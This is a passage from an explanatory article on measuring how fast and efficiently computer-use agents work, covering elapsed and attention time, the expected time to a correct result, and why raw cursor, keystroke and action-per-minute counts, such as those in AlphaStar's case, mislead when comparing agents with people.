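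The times also exclude the exploration, which cost roughly $20 to $50 per program with GPT-5. A $50 exploration adds five cents to each task if it is spread over a thousand tasks, and $5 if it is spread over ten.

### What has made agents faster

Grouping actions saves time because the agent makes fewer model calls. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra at its highest reasoning effort with and without grouping. It scored 91.6% both ways, but took 127 seconds per task with grouping and 183 when it had to look at a new screenshot after every action. For grouping to work, the model must be able to predict what the screen will look like a few actions ahead, since an unexpected dialog box can make the remaining clicks land in the wrong place.

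An agent can turn a recurring procedure into a program, which can reduce cost more than time. Bai and colleagues describe a system called ActionEngine that does this. It reduced model calls from 10.2 to 1.8 and cost from $0.71 to $0.06, but only halved the elapsed time, from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds.

Shorter histories reduce how much the model reads at each step. If the agent keeps only the last few screenshots, or replaces older steps with a summary, the total reading grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of roughly with its square. Compressing the history cut computation by 29% in HiconAgent, a system in Bai and colleagues' survey. However, the agent may drop something it needs later, such as an amount it read on a receipt twenty steps earlier.

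Caching keeps the whole history but avoids processing it again. The server stores its intermediate results for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed, so it processes only the new part. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for failing agents, 61.6% of the input tokens came from a cache. These stored results take up a lot of memory, so other methods compress them. One, ST-Lite, made the model write 2.45 times as fast, but the whole process became only 1.40 times as fast because reading the prompt took as long as before.

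Smaller models are faster per call, and an agent can keep the large model for the tasks that need it. The coding agents in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) start every task on a smaller model and move to a larger one after a failure or a timeout. If the small model takes time $t_S$ and succeeds with probability $p_S$, and the large one takes $t_L$, the average time is

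$$t_S + (1-p_S)\,t_L$$

This is shorter than using the large model alone if $t_S < p_S\,t_L$. Suppose the small model takes two minutes and the large one six. If the small model solves 60% of the tasks, the average is 4.4 minutes, but if it solves only 30%, the average is 6.2 minutes, which is longer than using the large model alone. The formula assumes that the system detects every failure.

Some of these methods also add work. Bai and colleagues report that RegionFocus, which zooms in on parts of the screen to improve grounding, added about two-thirds to the cost of an attempt. They also warn that many papers count savings in one stage but not what a new checker or screen reader adds elsewhere. Measuring the task from start to finish would show whether the user gains anything.

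### Why elapsed times are hard to reproduce

The same agent can take twice as long in a different test. One reason is that a busy provider may respond slowly or make the agent wait if it has sent too many requests. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, includes these delays in its times. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) leaves out the waits that providers impose. If an agent works for five minutes and has to wait two minutes before sending its next request, its time would be seven minutes under the first rule and five under the second.

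Hardware matters most for open models, which researchers can run on their own graphics processors. Aggarwal and colleagues use the same type of processor for all the models they host. But they can't control the hardware behind commercial models, and providers can change the speed or price at any time.

More reasoning effort can make an agent slower or faster. Raising it from low to medium increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's time per OSWorld task from 127 to 250 seconds without changing its score. The same change cut the time of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from 492 to 268 seconds and raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the older model had kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. The harness also affects the time. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort took 74 seconds when researchers called the model directly and 145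 seconds in OpenAI's Codex, where it also scored higher.

Page loading takes time, and so do the pauses that test software adds to allow for it. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returns a screenshot within milliseconds of an action. It cut the computer's own processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one case, Astra opened the Save As dialog and received a screenshot taken before the dialog had appeared. It requested a new screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the dialog. The two-second pause that the faster connection removed would have taken less time.

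Running many tasks in parallel can slow each one down, though not always by much. In *CURA*, the median model call took 6.8 seconds normally and 7.6 seconds with 34 virtual machines running at once. Parallel runs can also make reported times misleading. That test finished 347 tasks in about 2.2 hours, or one every 23 seconds, but each task could have occupied one of the 34 machines for almost 13 minutes on average. The longer time matters to a user waiting for one task, while a company with thousands of tasks might care more about how often one finishes. Parallel runs also complicate computing costs. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* counts each task's full running time even when several share a processor, so four tasks that share one processor for an hour count as four processor-hours.

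An agent can take different amounts of time on two attempts at the same task, even with everything else fixed. Astra cleaned up a column of movie titles in 40 seconds when it filled all the rows with one formula, and in 97 seconds when it entered formulas row by row. Averages vary much less; over five runs of the 50 tasks, Astra's mean time had a standard deviation of only 2.2 seconds. A single timed example, such as the 12 minutes for double-spacing two paragraphs, is therefore weak evidence about an agent's usual speed.

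### When a slow agent faces a harder task

When the screen changes by itself, an agent's slowness affects more than how long the task takes. *OSWorld 2.0* distinguishes two cases. In "streaming interaction", the display changes between the agent's observation and its action, as when a pop-up moves around a hotel booking site. In a "dynamic environment", the task itself changes, for example when an email arrives with a new requirement.

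Suppose a pop-up jumps to a new place every 10 seconds, and an agent clicks where it was $L$ seconds ago. If the screenshot comes at a random moment and $L$ is under 10, the chance that the pop-up is still there is $1 - L/10$. When each try is independent, the average time needed to close it is

$$\frac{L}{1-L/10}$$

A person who reacts in half a second hits the pop-up 95% of the time. An agent with a delay of 6.8 seconds, the median for one model call in *CURA*, hits it 32% of the time and needs an average of 21 seconds. Halving the delay to 3.4 seconds would cut the average to about 5 seconds, a quarter as long. With a delay of 10 seconds or more, the agent would miss unless the pop-up happened to return.

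The slow agent also makes about three clicks where the person makes one. This worsens its step ratio even if each click is sensible, and its success rate also falls if it runs out of steps. To separate slowness from poor judgment, researchers could freeze the screen while the model is thinking and compare the results with those from the normal test. The frozen version would not measure how well the agent copes with a real website, which doesn't pause while the model thinks.

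### The time to a correct result

A user generally wants a correct result, and an attempt that fails has to be repeated. Let $t$ be the time for one attempt, $c$ the time to check it, and $p$ the probability that it succeeds. Every attempt takes $t + c$, and with probability $1-p$ the user is back at the start. The expected total time $E$ is therefore

$$E = (t+c) + (1-p)E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{t+c}{p}$$

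In an invented example, an agent needs 6 minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a person needs 3 minutes and succeeds 75% of the time. Checking an attempt takes one minute for both. The expected time to produce a correct result is $7/0.8 = 8.75$ minutes for the agent and $4/0.75 \approx 5.3$ minutes for the person. The agent takes twice as long per attempt but only about 1.6 times as long per correct result, because checking takes the same time for both and the agent fails less often.

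The time $t$ has to be the average over all attempts, including failures, which often take longer. In *CURA*, failed tasks cost 3.7 times as much as solved ones on average ($0.312 against $0.085) because they ran longer. The same formula works for money. With a success rate of 80%, the average attempt at these prices would cost about 13 cents, and a correct result about 16 cents. Using only the cost of solved tasks would put a correct result at less than 11 cents.

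The formula assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is often false for current agents. Astra at low effort fully solved 87.2% of the 50 OSWorld tasks in an average run. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of five would have succeeded more than 99.99% of the time, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that five attempts solved only 88.0% of the tasks. Astra solved 42 tasks every time and failed six every time, so repeating a failed task would mostly have wasted time.

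It may be better to let the agent try once and have a person take over if it fails. In the invented example, this takes $7 + 0.2 \times 5.3 \approx 8.1$ minutes on average, slightly less than letting the agent repeat the task until it succeeds. This approach also works for tasks the agent would fail every time.

The other assumption is that the check catches every error and never rejects correct work. If the user overlooks a quarter of the agent's failures, 85% of attempts pass the check instead of 80%, and the average time falls to $7/0.85 \approx 8.2$ minutes. This makes the agent seem faster, but about 6% of the accepted results are wrong. The agent's report that it has finished can't replace the check. In *CURA*, the agent was right 88% of the time when it announced completion within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

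### Counting only human attention

A user can do something else while an agent works. If the user spends half a minute writing the instruction and then only checks the results, the expected attention time is

$$0.5 + \frac{c}{p} = 0.5 + \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.75 \text{ minutes}$$

Doing the task by hand takes 5.3 minutes of the user's attention. Counting the half minute it takes to give the instruction, the agent finishes almost four minutes later than the user would by hand, but it saves the user about three and a half minutes of work.

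Elapsed time is the right measure when someone has to wait for the result, for example when a customer is on the phone or the next piece of work depends on it. Attention time is the right measure when the agent works in the background and the deadline is far enough away. At 1.75 minutes of attention per correct result, one person running four or five agents at once could supervise about 34 correct results per hour, compared with about 11 by hand. This advantage disappears if the user watches the agent the whole time, perhaps because a wrong click could send a payment, since attention time is then at least as long as elapsed time.

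Attention time alone can make a poor agent look good. In this example, an agent that succeeded on only 21% of attempts would need slightly less attention than doing the task by hand, but the user would wait more than half an hour for a correct result. The calculation also leaves out interruptions. If each check takes another minute because the user has to find their place again in other work, the original agent's attention time rises from 1.75 to 3 minutes.

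The total cost of using an agent is the model's price plus the cost of the user's time. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the 5.3 minutes a person takes to do the task by hand cost $2.67, and the 1.75 minutes of attention spent when using the agent cost about $0.88. If each attempt by the agent costs $0.50, close to what Astra costs on OSWorld, a correct result costs about $1.50 in total. At GTA1's reported $2.43 per attempt, a correct result would cost about $3.91, more than doing the task by hand.

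## Why cursor movement and other raw input counts mislead

A log of raw input can record every cursor position, key press and click, which elapsed time and cost don't capture. These measurements have a known meaning for people, because they come from a hand moving a device. An agent's measurements mostly reflect the software that carries out the model's commands, so comparing its cursor travel or key presses directly with a person's is misleading.

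### What cursor data measure in people

Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, predicts how long a person takes to point at something. Its usual form today is

$$MT = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{W}+1\right)$$

$MT$ is the movement time, $D$ is the distance to the target, $W$ is the target's width along the direction of movement, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty and is measured in bits. It depends only on the ratio of distance to width, so a target that is twice as far away and twice as wide takes the same time to reach.

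Klar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour*, had six people click on targets of three widths at three distances. For one of these people they report a fit of $a = 0.46$ and $b = 0.09$, with times in seconds. At those values, moving the cursor 900 pixels to a target 30 pixels wide takes

$$0.46 + 0.09\,\log_2(31) \approx 0.91 \text{ s}$$

and moving it the same distance to a target 90 pixels wide takes about 0.77 seconds. The fit is loose. It accounts for 41% of the variation in that person's times, and 900 pixels is slightly beyond the longest distance tested, which was 850. But the range is narrow in any case. From the easiest target in the experiment to the hardest, the predicted time rises only from 0.61 to 0.95 seconds. The keystroke-level model, which uses a standard 1.1 seconds for every pointing movement, therefore loses little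 by ignoring the differences.

Tripling the width of the target saves this person about 0.14 seconds per click, or 1.6 seconds over twelve clicks. That total is less than a quarter of the median time for a single model call in *CURA*, 6.8 seconds, so differences in pointing speed can hardly affect a comparison with an agent that calls its model before every click.

A person's cursor path also contains information that movement time doesn't. People move quickly towards the target and then slow down, often making one or more small corrections, especially if the target is small or far away. They also use the extra room on large targets. The clicks of the person in the study had a standard deviation of about 19 pixels on targets 100 pixels wide, but only 5 pixels on targets 20 pixels wide, and the person tended to stop on the near side of the wide ones. A designer can use such data to find buttons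 that are too small or too far from where people need them.

The distance to a target doesn't affect how long an agent takes if its software places the cursor directly at a pair of coordinates, since 900 pixels take no longer than nine. Target size does matter, but for a different reason than it does for a person. Suppose an agent aims at the middle of a button with an error whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. It will hit a 30-pixel target about 87% of the time and a 90-pixel target practically always. If every miss requires another model call of 6.8 seconds, and the errors are independent, the smaller target adds about one second on average, several times the 0.14 seconds it adds for the person. This delay comes from grounding and repeated model calls, so the length of the cursor's path would be a poor way to detect it.

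### A straight path to the wrong button

Movement efficiency is the straight-line distance between the start and end of a movement, divided by the length of the path the cursor took. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, write it as

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert p_N - p_0\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - p_{i-1}\rVert}$$

where $p_0$ to $p_N$ are the recorded cursor positions. A perfectly straight movement scores 1. The name suggests that a high score is good, but Choudhary and colleagues use the measure to tell people from software, and treat values near 1 as typical of automated movement. For people they use a mean of 0.55, estimated from recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. A cursor with that score travels about 1.8 times the straight-line distance. For simple scripted bots they use a mean of 0.92, which is an assumption in their simulation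 and not a measurement.

The measure takes no account of where the cursor ought to go. In the invented example below, the user wants to save a document.

| Attempt | Straight-line distance | Path length | Movement efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person moves to Save in a curve | 500 px | 640 px | 0.78 | Saved |
| Agent jumps to Save | 500 px | 500 px | 1.00 | Saved |
| Agent jumps to Delete | 300 px | 300 px | 1.00 | Deleted |

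An agent whose cursor jumps straight to each target gets a perfect score for every movement, however badly it chooses its targets. Even an agent that deletes the document can have a perfect score and the shortest path.

The score also depends on how the researcher divides the cursor's path into movements. If the agent jumps 500 pixels to the Save button and then 500 pixels back to the text, each jump scores 1. But if the researcher treats the whole attempt as one movement, it scores 0, because the cursor finishes where it started and the straight-line distance is zero. Neither score measures how well the agent worked.

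Even a count of sudden cursor jumps can wrongly suggest that an agent moves the cursor more smoothly than people do. Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers from a program. One of their measures was the share of clicks that came right after a jump, defined as a movement of more than 100 pixels in under 50 milliseconds. For people, the share was around 5%. For the agent, it was zero in every session because Playwright didn't produce the movement events that would have registered as a jump.

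Choudhary and colleagues concluded that the signal useful for identifying agents came from how the automation library generates events, not from the model's reasoning. They had expected agents to pause while the model works and then act in a burst, so they measured how often the gap between actions exceeded one second. Such gaps may well exist, but when they removed all the features based on this pattern, their classifiers still identified every agent session. This matters for measuring efficiency because a different library could change the input log while the model makes exactly the same decisions.

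### Finishing the task without moving the cursor

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a cursor path is unnecessary. It compared seven browsing agents with 56 undergraduates on a website built to record the events a browser reports, such as cursor movements and key presses. Each agent made 1,000 attempts, divided equally among booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum discussion. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern.

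All seven agents completed all the tasks, typically within three minutes. None moved the cursor continuously. For each click, the website recorded a single movement event at the click's location, immediately followed by the button press and release. The students produced a stream of movement events between clicks.

Since every agent succeeded, the study can't show whether some kinds of input are linked to more success than others. It does show that agents can finish ordinary web tasks with no cursor path, and that their other input can differ enormously when the outcome is the same. Text entry is the best example. The last column below is calculated for a 200-character forum reply, using the methods Wang and colleagues describe.

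| Who enters the text | Method | Key presses |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | About 200, plus corrections |
| Browser Use, Manus | Simulated typing | About 200 |
| Skyvern | Inserts the text directly, except for the last 20 characters, which it types | 20 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | 2 |
| Atlas | Triggers a paste without using the keyboard | 0 |
| Claude for Chrome | Sets the contents of the field directly, or types if told to | 0 or about 200 |

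All three agents have to produce the same 200 characters with a model, which takes time and costs money. Counting key presses would still make Skyvern ten times as efficient as Browser Use, and ChatGPT Agent a hundred times as efficient. The simulated typing is very fast, with average gaps between keys of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, while the keystroke-level model allows an average human typist 280 milliseconds per key. Pasting saves a person a lot of time, but elapsed time already includes that saving.

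The instructions can also change the count. For the forum task, Wang and colleagues told the agents to type their reply instead of pasting it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method, so its key presses went from none to one per character, though its reply was no better or worse.

Similar counts can have different causes. The delete key accounted for 7% of Manus's key presses and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students used delete and backspace about as often. People usually press these keys because they have made a mistake or changed their mind. Manus pressed delete before filling in a field, probably to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed one version of a text, deleted it, and typed another with the same meaning. Only Skyvern's deletions look like wasted work, but readers couldn't tell this from the totals alone.

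Counts of field changes and scrolling can mislead too. On the flight-booking form, Browser Use triggered about twice as many field changes as the other agents because its code empties each field before filling it. On average, ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students, while most of the other agents scrolled less. Some agents went directly to an element further down the page, which suggests they had read the page's underlying structure and already knew where the element was. A short scrolling distance can therefore mean an agent found its target without searching, or that it never looked at the rest of the page.

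### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that agents don't move the cursor. The researchers ran six agents 30 times each on a set of seven small test pages. On the pages with an email field and a submit button, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each moved the mouse more than 150 pixels and made around 40 to 70 key presses. Skyvern had the shortest cursor paths. Skyvern and AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft, submitted text with almost no key presses.

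Kang and colleagues attribute these differences to how the agents find and use elements on a page. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT work mainly from screenshots, so they click at coordinates and enter text one character at a time. Skyvern and AutoGen select an element, such as a text field, and have Playwright act on it directly. How far the cursor travelled also depended on the page. AutoGen's cursor moved little except on a page where it had to scroll through a panel and click a button at the bottom.

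The 150 pixels don't necessarily conflict with *FP-Agent*, because the two studies measured movement differently. Kang and colleagues added up the length of the cursor's path on each page, while Wang and colleagues looked for a continuous run of movement events between clicks. If an agent clicks on an email field and then on a button 160 pixels to its right, the browser might record only two cursor positions. Kang's method would give a path of 160 pixels, and Wang's would find no continuous movement.

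It is also possible that some of the agents in the later study moved the cursor gradually. The number of recorded positions could show whether they did, but the length of the path couldn't, since a jump and a slow straight movement cover the same distance. Kang and colleagues' software saved at most one position every 16 milliseconds, so a movement lasting half a second would leave about 30 positions, compared with one for a jump.

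Claude pressed dozens of keys in one study and, by default, none in the other. Different definitions can't explain that gap, but the difference in software probably does. Wang and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, whereas Kang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's computer use tool. When Claude decides to enter an email address, the two products can produce quite different events.

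The results for Skyvern don't match either. The version that Wang and colleagues tested used only key presses to type texts of up to 20 characters, which would include many email addresses. In Kang and colleagues' study, Skyvern pressed almost no keys. A different version or setting would be enough to cause this difference. Researchers who publish input counts therefore need to state the product, its version and the automation library, as well as the model. Otherwise, two sets of counts for "Claude" or "Skyvern" may describe programs that operate the browser in different ways.

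In one test by Kang and colleagues, the agents that had moved the cursor more on other pages were not better at exploring the page. The page had a button that appeared only when the cursor was over a panel, so a person would have to move the mouse there to find it. Kang and colleagues wanted to see whether agents would find the button that way or by reading the page's code. Only AutoGen and Browser Use, which both read a page's structure, clicked it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which had longer cursor paths on the email pages, all missed it.

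### The three-click rule

Web designers had a similar argument about counting people's clicks. According to the "three-click rule", visitors should be able to reach any content on a website within three clicks, or they will get frustrated and leave. The rule encouraged design choices such as menus with many entries and few levels.

In *Testing the Three-Click Rule*, Joshua Porter, then a research consultant on web usability, checked the rule against data from 44 people who attempted 620 tasks with more than 8,000 clicks. People were no more likely to give up after three clicks than after twelve, and some visited as many as 25 pages. Successful and unsuccessful attempts had the same distribution of lengths, with about 80% of each ending by the fifteenth click, so the number of clicks didn't predict whether someone would succeed.

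The number of clicks also didn't predict how users felt about the site. The share of dissatisfied users ranged from 46% to 61% across attempts of different lengths, with no sign that shorter attempts left people happier. Users complained about having to click too much, but Porter thinks they were really complaining about not finding what they wanted. People who found it didn't mention the clicks.

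The data undermine the idea that a click count can stand in for success or satisfaction, but they come from one study of website navigation, and Porter gives few details about the tasks. The study also doesn't prove that extra clicks are harmless. They take up time in a form that an employee fills in a hundred times a day.

Porter describes an earlier study of online shops in which people who visited more pages bought less. This seems to support the rule, but the people who failed were the ones who kept pressing the Back button, a recognisable sign that the last page had been wrong. This agrees with Gwizdka and Spence's finding that people whose paths are more similar to the best one are more likely to succeed. Likewise, five returns to the same menu in an agent's log are more informative than a total of 30 clicks.

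### AlphaStar's actions per minute

Comparing the raw input of AI and people has caused at least one public dispute. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won five games of StarCraft II against each of two professional players, TLO and MaNa. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and control armies without taking turns, so speed matters a great deal. Players usually measure speed in actions per minute.

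When DeepMind announced the result in January 2019, it said that AlphaStar had won through better decisions and not through faster clicking. It put the program's average at 280 actions per minute, below that of professionals, according to Mein-MMO's *Google’s AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated*. Many players disagreed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, then went through the recorded games. These are the figures for the second game against MaNa:

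| | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions per minute | 180 | 270 |
| Highest rate over five seconds | 495 | 615 |
| When the peak occurred | In combat, near the end | Early in the game, before any fighting |
| Main content of the peak | Precise orders to fighting units | Switching back and forth between selections without giving orders |

The first two rows misleadingly make AlphaStar look slower than MaNa, as the last two rows show. MaNa's fastest input had little or no effect on the game and may just have been a way to warm up his fingers, while AlphaStar's won the battle that probably decided the game.

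Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between human professionals. Their five-second peaks often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but were mostly between 200 and 350 during combat. He found no clear case of a person exceeding about 450 in combat once he discounted repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in combat 14 times, and in each of its wins against MaNa it peaked at almost 500 or more. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the match, though he was less sure that speed was the main reason it won.

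His classification was partly subjective, because he had to judge from the recordings whether a player was mainly fighting, and he admits he is no expert at the game. A precise order to one unit counts as one action, and so does each repeat when a player holds down a key. In one ten-second burst by a top player, about a third of the 100 actions came from holding down keys. Korzekwa also played two games against the built-in computer opponent. In one he added as many pointless actions as he could, which raised his average from 50 to 130 actions per minute, but he did about as well in both.

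The length of the period over which actions are counted also changes the result. The discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* links to an analysis in which AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute over some five-second periods and 1,500 over fractions of a second. An average over the whole game hides these bursts, so it may be the least useful figure for a program that can save its actions for the decisive moments.

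AlphaStar and the professionals also had different interfaces. A person sees one part of the map at a time, moves the view, selects units with the mouse and sometimes misclicks. AlphaStar received a list of the units and their properties and sent orders directly, so it couldn't misclick. In all the games it won, it could also get information from the entire visible map without moving the view. The tool Korzekwa used to count actions left out view movements, so the totals didn't include the effort humans spent looking around.

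DeepMind later restricted the program so that it had to move its view of the map and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. That works out to 264 per minute. But Korzekwa saw peaks of up to 380 per minute in recordings of games that players believed they had played against the restricted version. Perhaps some of those opponents weren't AlphaStar, or perhaps the limit and the counting tool defined an action differently. A limit on actions is hard to interpret without the rule for counting them.

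Office work is less hectic than StarCraft II, but the same difficulties arise. A click count may be low because an agent is doing the work with a script, or high because a person is fidgeting while a page loads. To separate useful input from the rest, someone has to look at what each action did to the document or form, and that makes the raw count unnecessary.

### Where raw input data are useful

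Raw input is valuable when the question is about the input itself. Failed drags are a good example, and sliders and drags are among the operations that cause agents trouble in *ComponentBench*. Imagine a horizontal slider that runs from 0 at pixel 100 to 100 at pixel 400. It is set to 20, so its handle is at pixel 160, and the agent should drag it to 80, which is at pixel 340. Three failed attempts might leave these records:

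| Mouse button pressed at | Released at | Slider afterwards | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 340 | 20 | The agent missed the handle |
| 160 | 325 | 75 | The agent misjudged the end point |
| 160 | 340 | 20 | The slider didn't register the drag |

A check of the final state would mark all three attempts as failures without showing why. The log shows that two were grounding errors and that in the third the agent chose both points correctly. In the third attempt, the slider may need to receive cursor positions between the press and the release, which the automation software might not send. Changing the software could help, but a better model wouldn't. Differences between products also forced Wang and colleagues to leave drag-and-drop out of *FP-Agent*, because some of the seven agents didn't support it.

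Research on pointing also depends on cursor data. Klar and colleagues used such data to test a simulated user, a program that imitates how a person moves a mouse. It is based on active inference, a theory in which an organism acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The program sets the cursor's acceleration every 20 milliseconds and receives the cursor's position after a 100-millisecond delay, to roughly approximate human perception.

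The simulated user had the same slope in Fitts's law as the person, $b = 0.09$, but a constant of 0.22 seconds instead of 0.46, so it was about a quarter of a second faster at every target. That is an error in a program meant to behave like a person, though it would be an advantage if the goal were efficiency. Its cursor also swung back and forth around the target more than a person's does. Klar and colleagues tuned the program by hand to this one person's data, so the matching slope is only modest evidence that it would imitate other people well. Comparing cursor paths still makes sense here, because the program is supposed to reproduce them.

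A third use is to tell agents from people. A website might do this to measure its traffic or control access, and researchers could use it to check that the participants in a human baseline did the tasks themselves. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse data to identify the seven agents and the students. On tasks it had seen in training, it had an F1 score above 0.99, where F1 combines missed and false identifications and 1 is the best possible score. When they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Input patterns evidently depend on the task as well as on who is doing it.

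Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector also needs to be trained on agent sessions. A neural network trained only to distinguish people from simple bots classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. After the researchers added agents as a third category, their classifiers recognised every agent session in the tests. The human recordings came from CAPTCHAs and the agent recordings from ordinary web tasks, which could have made agents too easy to tell from people, but the result held when the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the type of task. All the agent sessions came from one model and one automation library, so other combinations may be harder to recognise.

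None of these classifiers measures how efficiently a person or agent works. An agent could become harder to distinguish from a person by moving the cursor slowly along a curve, but it would then take longer to do the same task.

The cursor's path does matter when an agent controls the cursor continuously and the task depends on where it goes, as in drawing or tracing the outline of an object in an image editor. Liu and colleagues included outline tracing in their tests of precise control. For an agent trained to do this, researchers could measure how far the cursor strays from the outline, how long the tracing takes and how often the agent has to correct it. Movement efficiency would still be the wrong measure, because a perfect tracing of a closed outline ends where it began, so its straight-line distance is zero and it gets the lowest possible score.

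## How a large interface space distorts the comparison

Two people doing the same task on a computer almost never click the same pixels, and they often take different routes through the menus. Researchers call the space of possible inputs high-dimensional because describing one attempt takes many numbers. A click needs two numbers, for its horizontal and vertical position, so ten clicks need twenty. Most of these differences don't affect the result, but sometimes moving a click by a few pixels changes it.

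### Counting the possible clicks

A screen that is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high has 921,600 positions to click on. The number of possible sequences of ten clicks is

$$921{,}600^{10} \approx 4\times10^{59}$$

A drag has a start and an end, so a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels allows about 850 billion drags, even ignoring the path in between. Key presses, scrolling and timing add more possible actions. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels allows about 3,300 times as many ten-click sequences as the smaller screen, though the tasks on it are no harder.

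Very few of these sequences differ in a way that matters. A button 100 pixels wide and 40 high covers 4,000 pixels, and clicking any of them does the same thing. If a task takes ten clicks on buttons of this size, about $10^{36}$ sequences complete it in the same way. A page with 50 usable elements offers only 50 clicks that do different things, or about $10^{17}$ sequences of ten. An agent that picks elements from an accessibility tree or by their Set-of-Marks numbers chooses from this much smaller set.

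The raw distance between two trajectories is therefore a poor measure of how similar they are. Suppose a researcher adds up the distances between an agent's clicks and those in a reference path:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's $i$-th click and $q_i$ is the reference click. In the invented example below, the user wants to delete the second row of a table. The row covers the vertical positions from 180 to 209, and the Delete button is 100 by 40 pixels.

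| Attempt | Click in the table | Click on Delete | Distance from reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (200, 183) | (650, 420) | 0 px | Second row deleted |
| A | (500, 205) | (610, 405) | 344 px | Second row deleted |
| B | (200, 178) | (650, 420) | 5 px | First row deleted |

B is almost perfect by distance and A is far off, but only A did what the user wanted. Like movement efficiency, the measure uses only coordinates, not the effects of the clicks. It also doesn't work for a third attempt that selects the right row and presses the Delete key, because a key press has no position on the screen.

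### More than one correct path

Comparing actions instead of coordinates has a similar problem. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, measures the share of steps where the agent's action matches the reference action for that step. If the reference uses an app's own back button and the agent uses the phone's, the step can count as a mismatch even though both lead to the same page. An agent that closes an advertisement and then follows the reference perfectly might match none of it, because each action comes one step late. The paper calls this measure conservative and reports completed tasks separately.

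A path recorded by a person isn't necessarily the shortest one either. In *MobileBench-OL* (2026), annotators recorded a "golden" path for each task in Chinese phone apps. One task is to find a company's customer service page. The shortest route takes four steps through the help center, but people usually don't realize this and may take seven. An agent that finds the short route would have a step ratio of 0.57 against a person who takes seven steps.

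*ElderBench* (2026) allows several routes by merging demonstrations into a graph. Each node is a state of the app, each arrow is an action that someone took there, and an agent's action is valid if it matches an arrow leading out of the current state. A click matches if it lands within 50 pixels of the recorded position. That tolerance suits the large controls on a phone's high-resolution screen, but in a desktop table with rows 30 pixels high, clicks on neighbouring rows would also match. The graph also contains only demonstrated routes, so any other correct route counts as wrong.

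Different drags can also have the same effect. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tests models on selecting text and cells, resizing objects and moving sliders. When a user selects text, dragging from the first word to the last has the same effect as dragging from the last to the first, and the benchmark accepts both. When a user widens a shape by its right edge, only the horizontal position of the release matters, but the benchmark accepts only releases inside a small box around one standard end point, with sides 5% as long as the shape's. Suppose a shape is 400 pixels wide and 200 high, and the task is to make it 30% wider. The model should release the handle 120 pixels to the right, inside a box 20 pixels wide and 10 high. Releasing it 50 pixels above the box would give exactly the same shape, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

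Bout and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the rule for simplicity. Because of the rule, their resizing scores partly measure whether a model follows the benchmark's convention. A program that carried out the drag and measured the shape afterwards would avoid the problem.

Even a simple task has no single correct path, though the length of a reference path is still a useful point of comparison. Subgoal scoring checks intermediate states and can leave the agent free to choose how it moves between them.

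### The same tasks through four interfaces

*ComponentBench* shows how much the agent's interface affects its success and step count. The benchmark has 2,910 tasks, 30 for each of 97 types of interface component, such as buttons, date pickers, sliders and text editors. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications, and Claude Code turned them into working web pages, nearly all using three component libraries common on real websites. A person did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording as the reference. These recordings average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds.

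In one of the harder tasks, the page shows three similar small tables labeled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter only the Invoices table for late payments in euros and then press that table's Apply button. A script checks the final state of the page, so an agent that chooses the right filters but doesn't press Apply fails.

The agents did the same tasks through four interfaces, with a limit of 20 steps:

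| Interface | What the agent receives | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Screenshot and text description of the elements | Names an element, one action per step |
| Set-of-Marks | Screenshot with numbered elements | Names an element, one action per step |
| Pixel | Screenshot only | Gives coordinates, one action per step |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and the page's underlying structure | Uses a richer set of tools, up to four actions per step |

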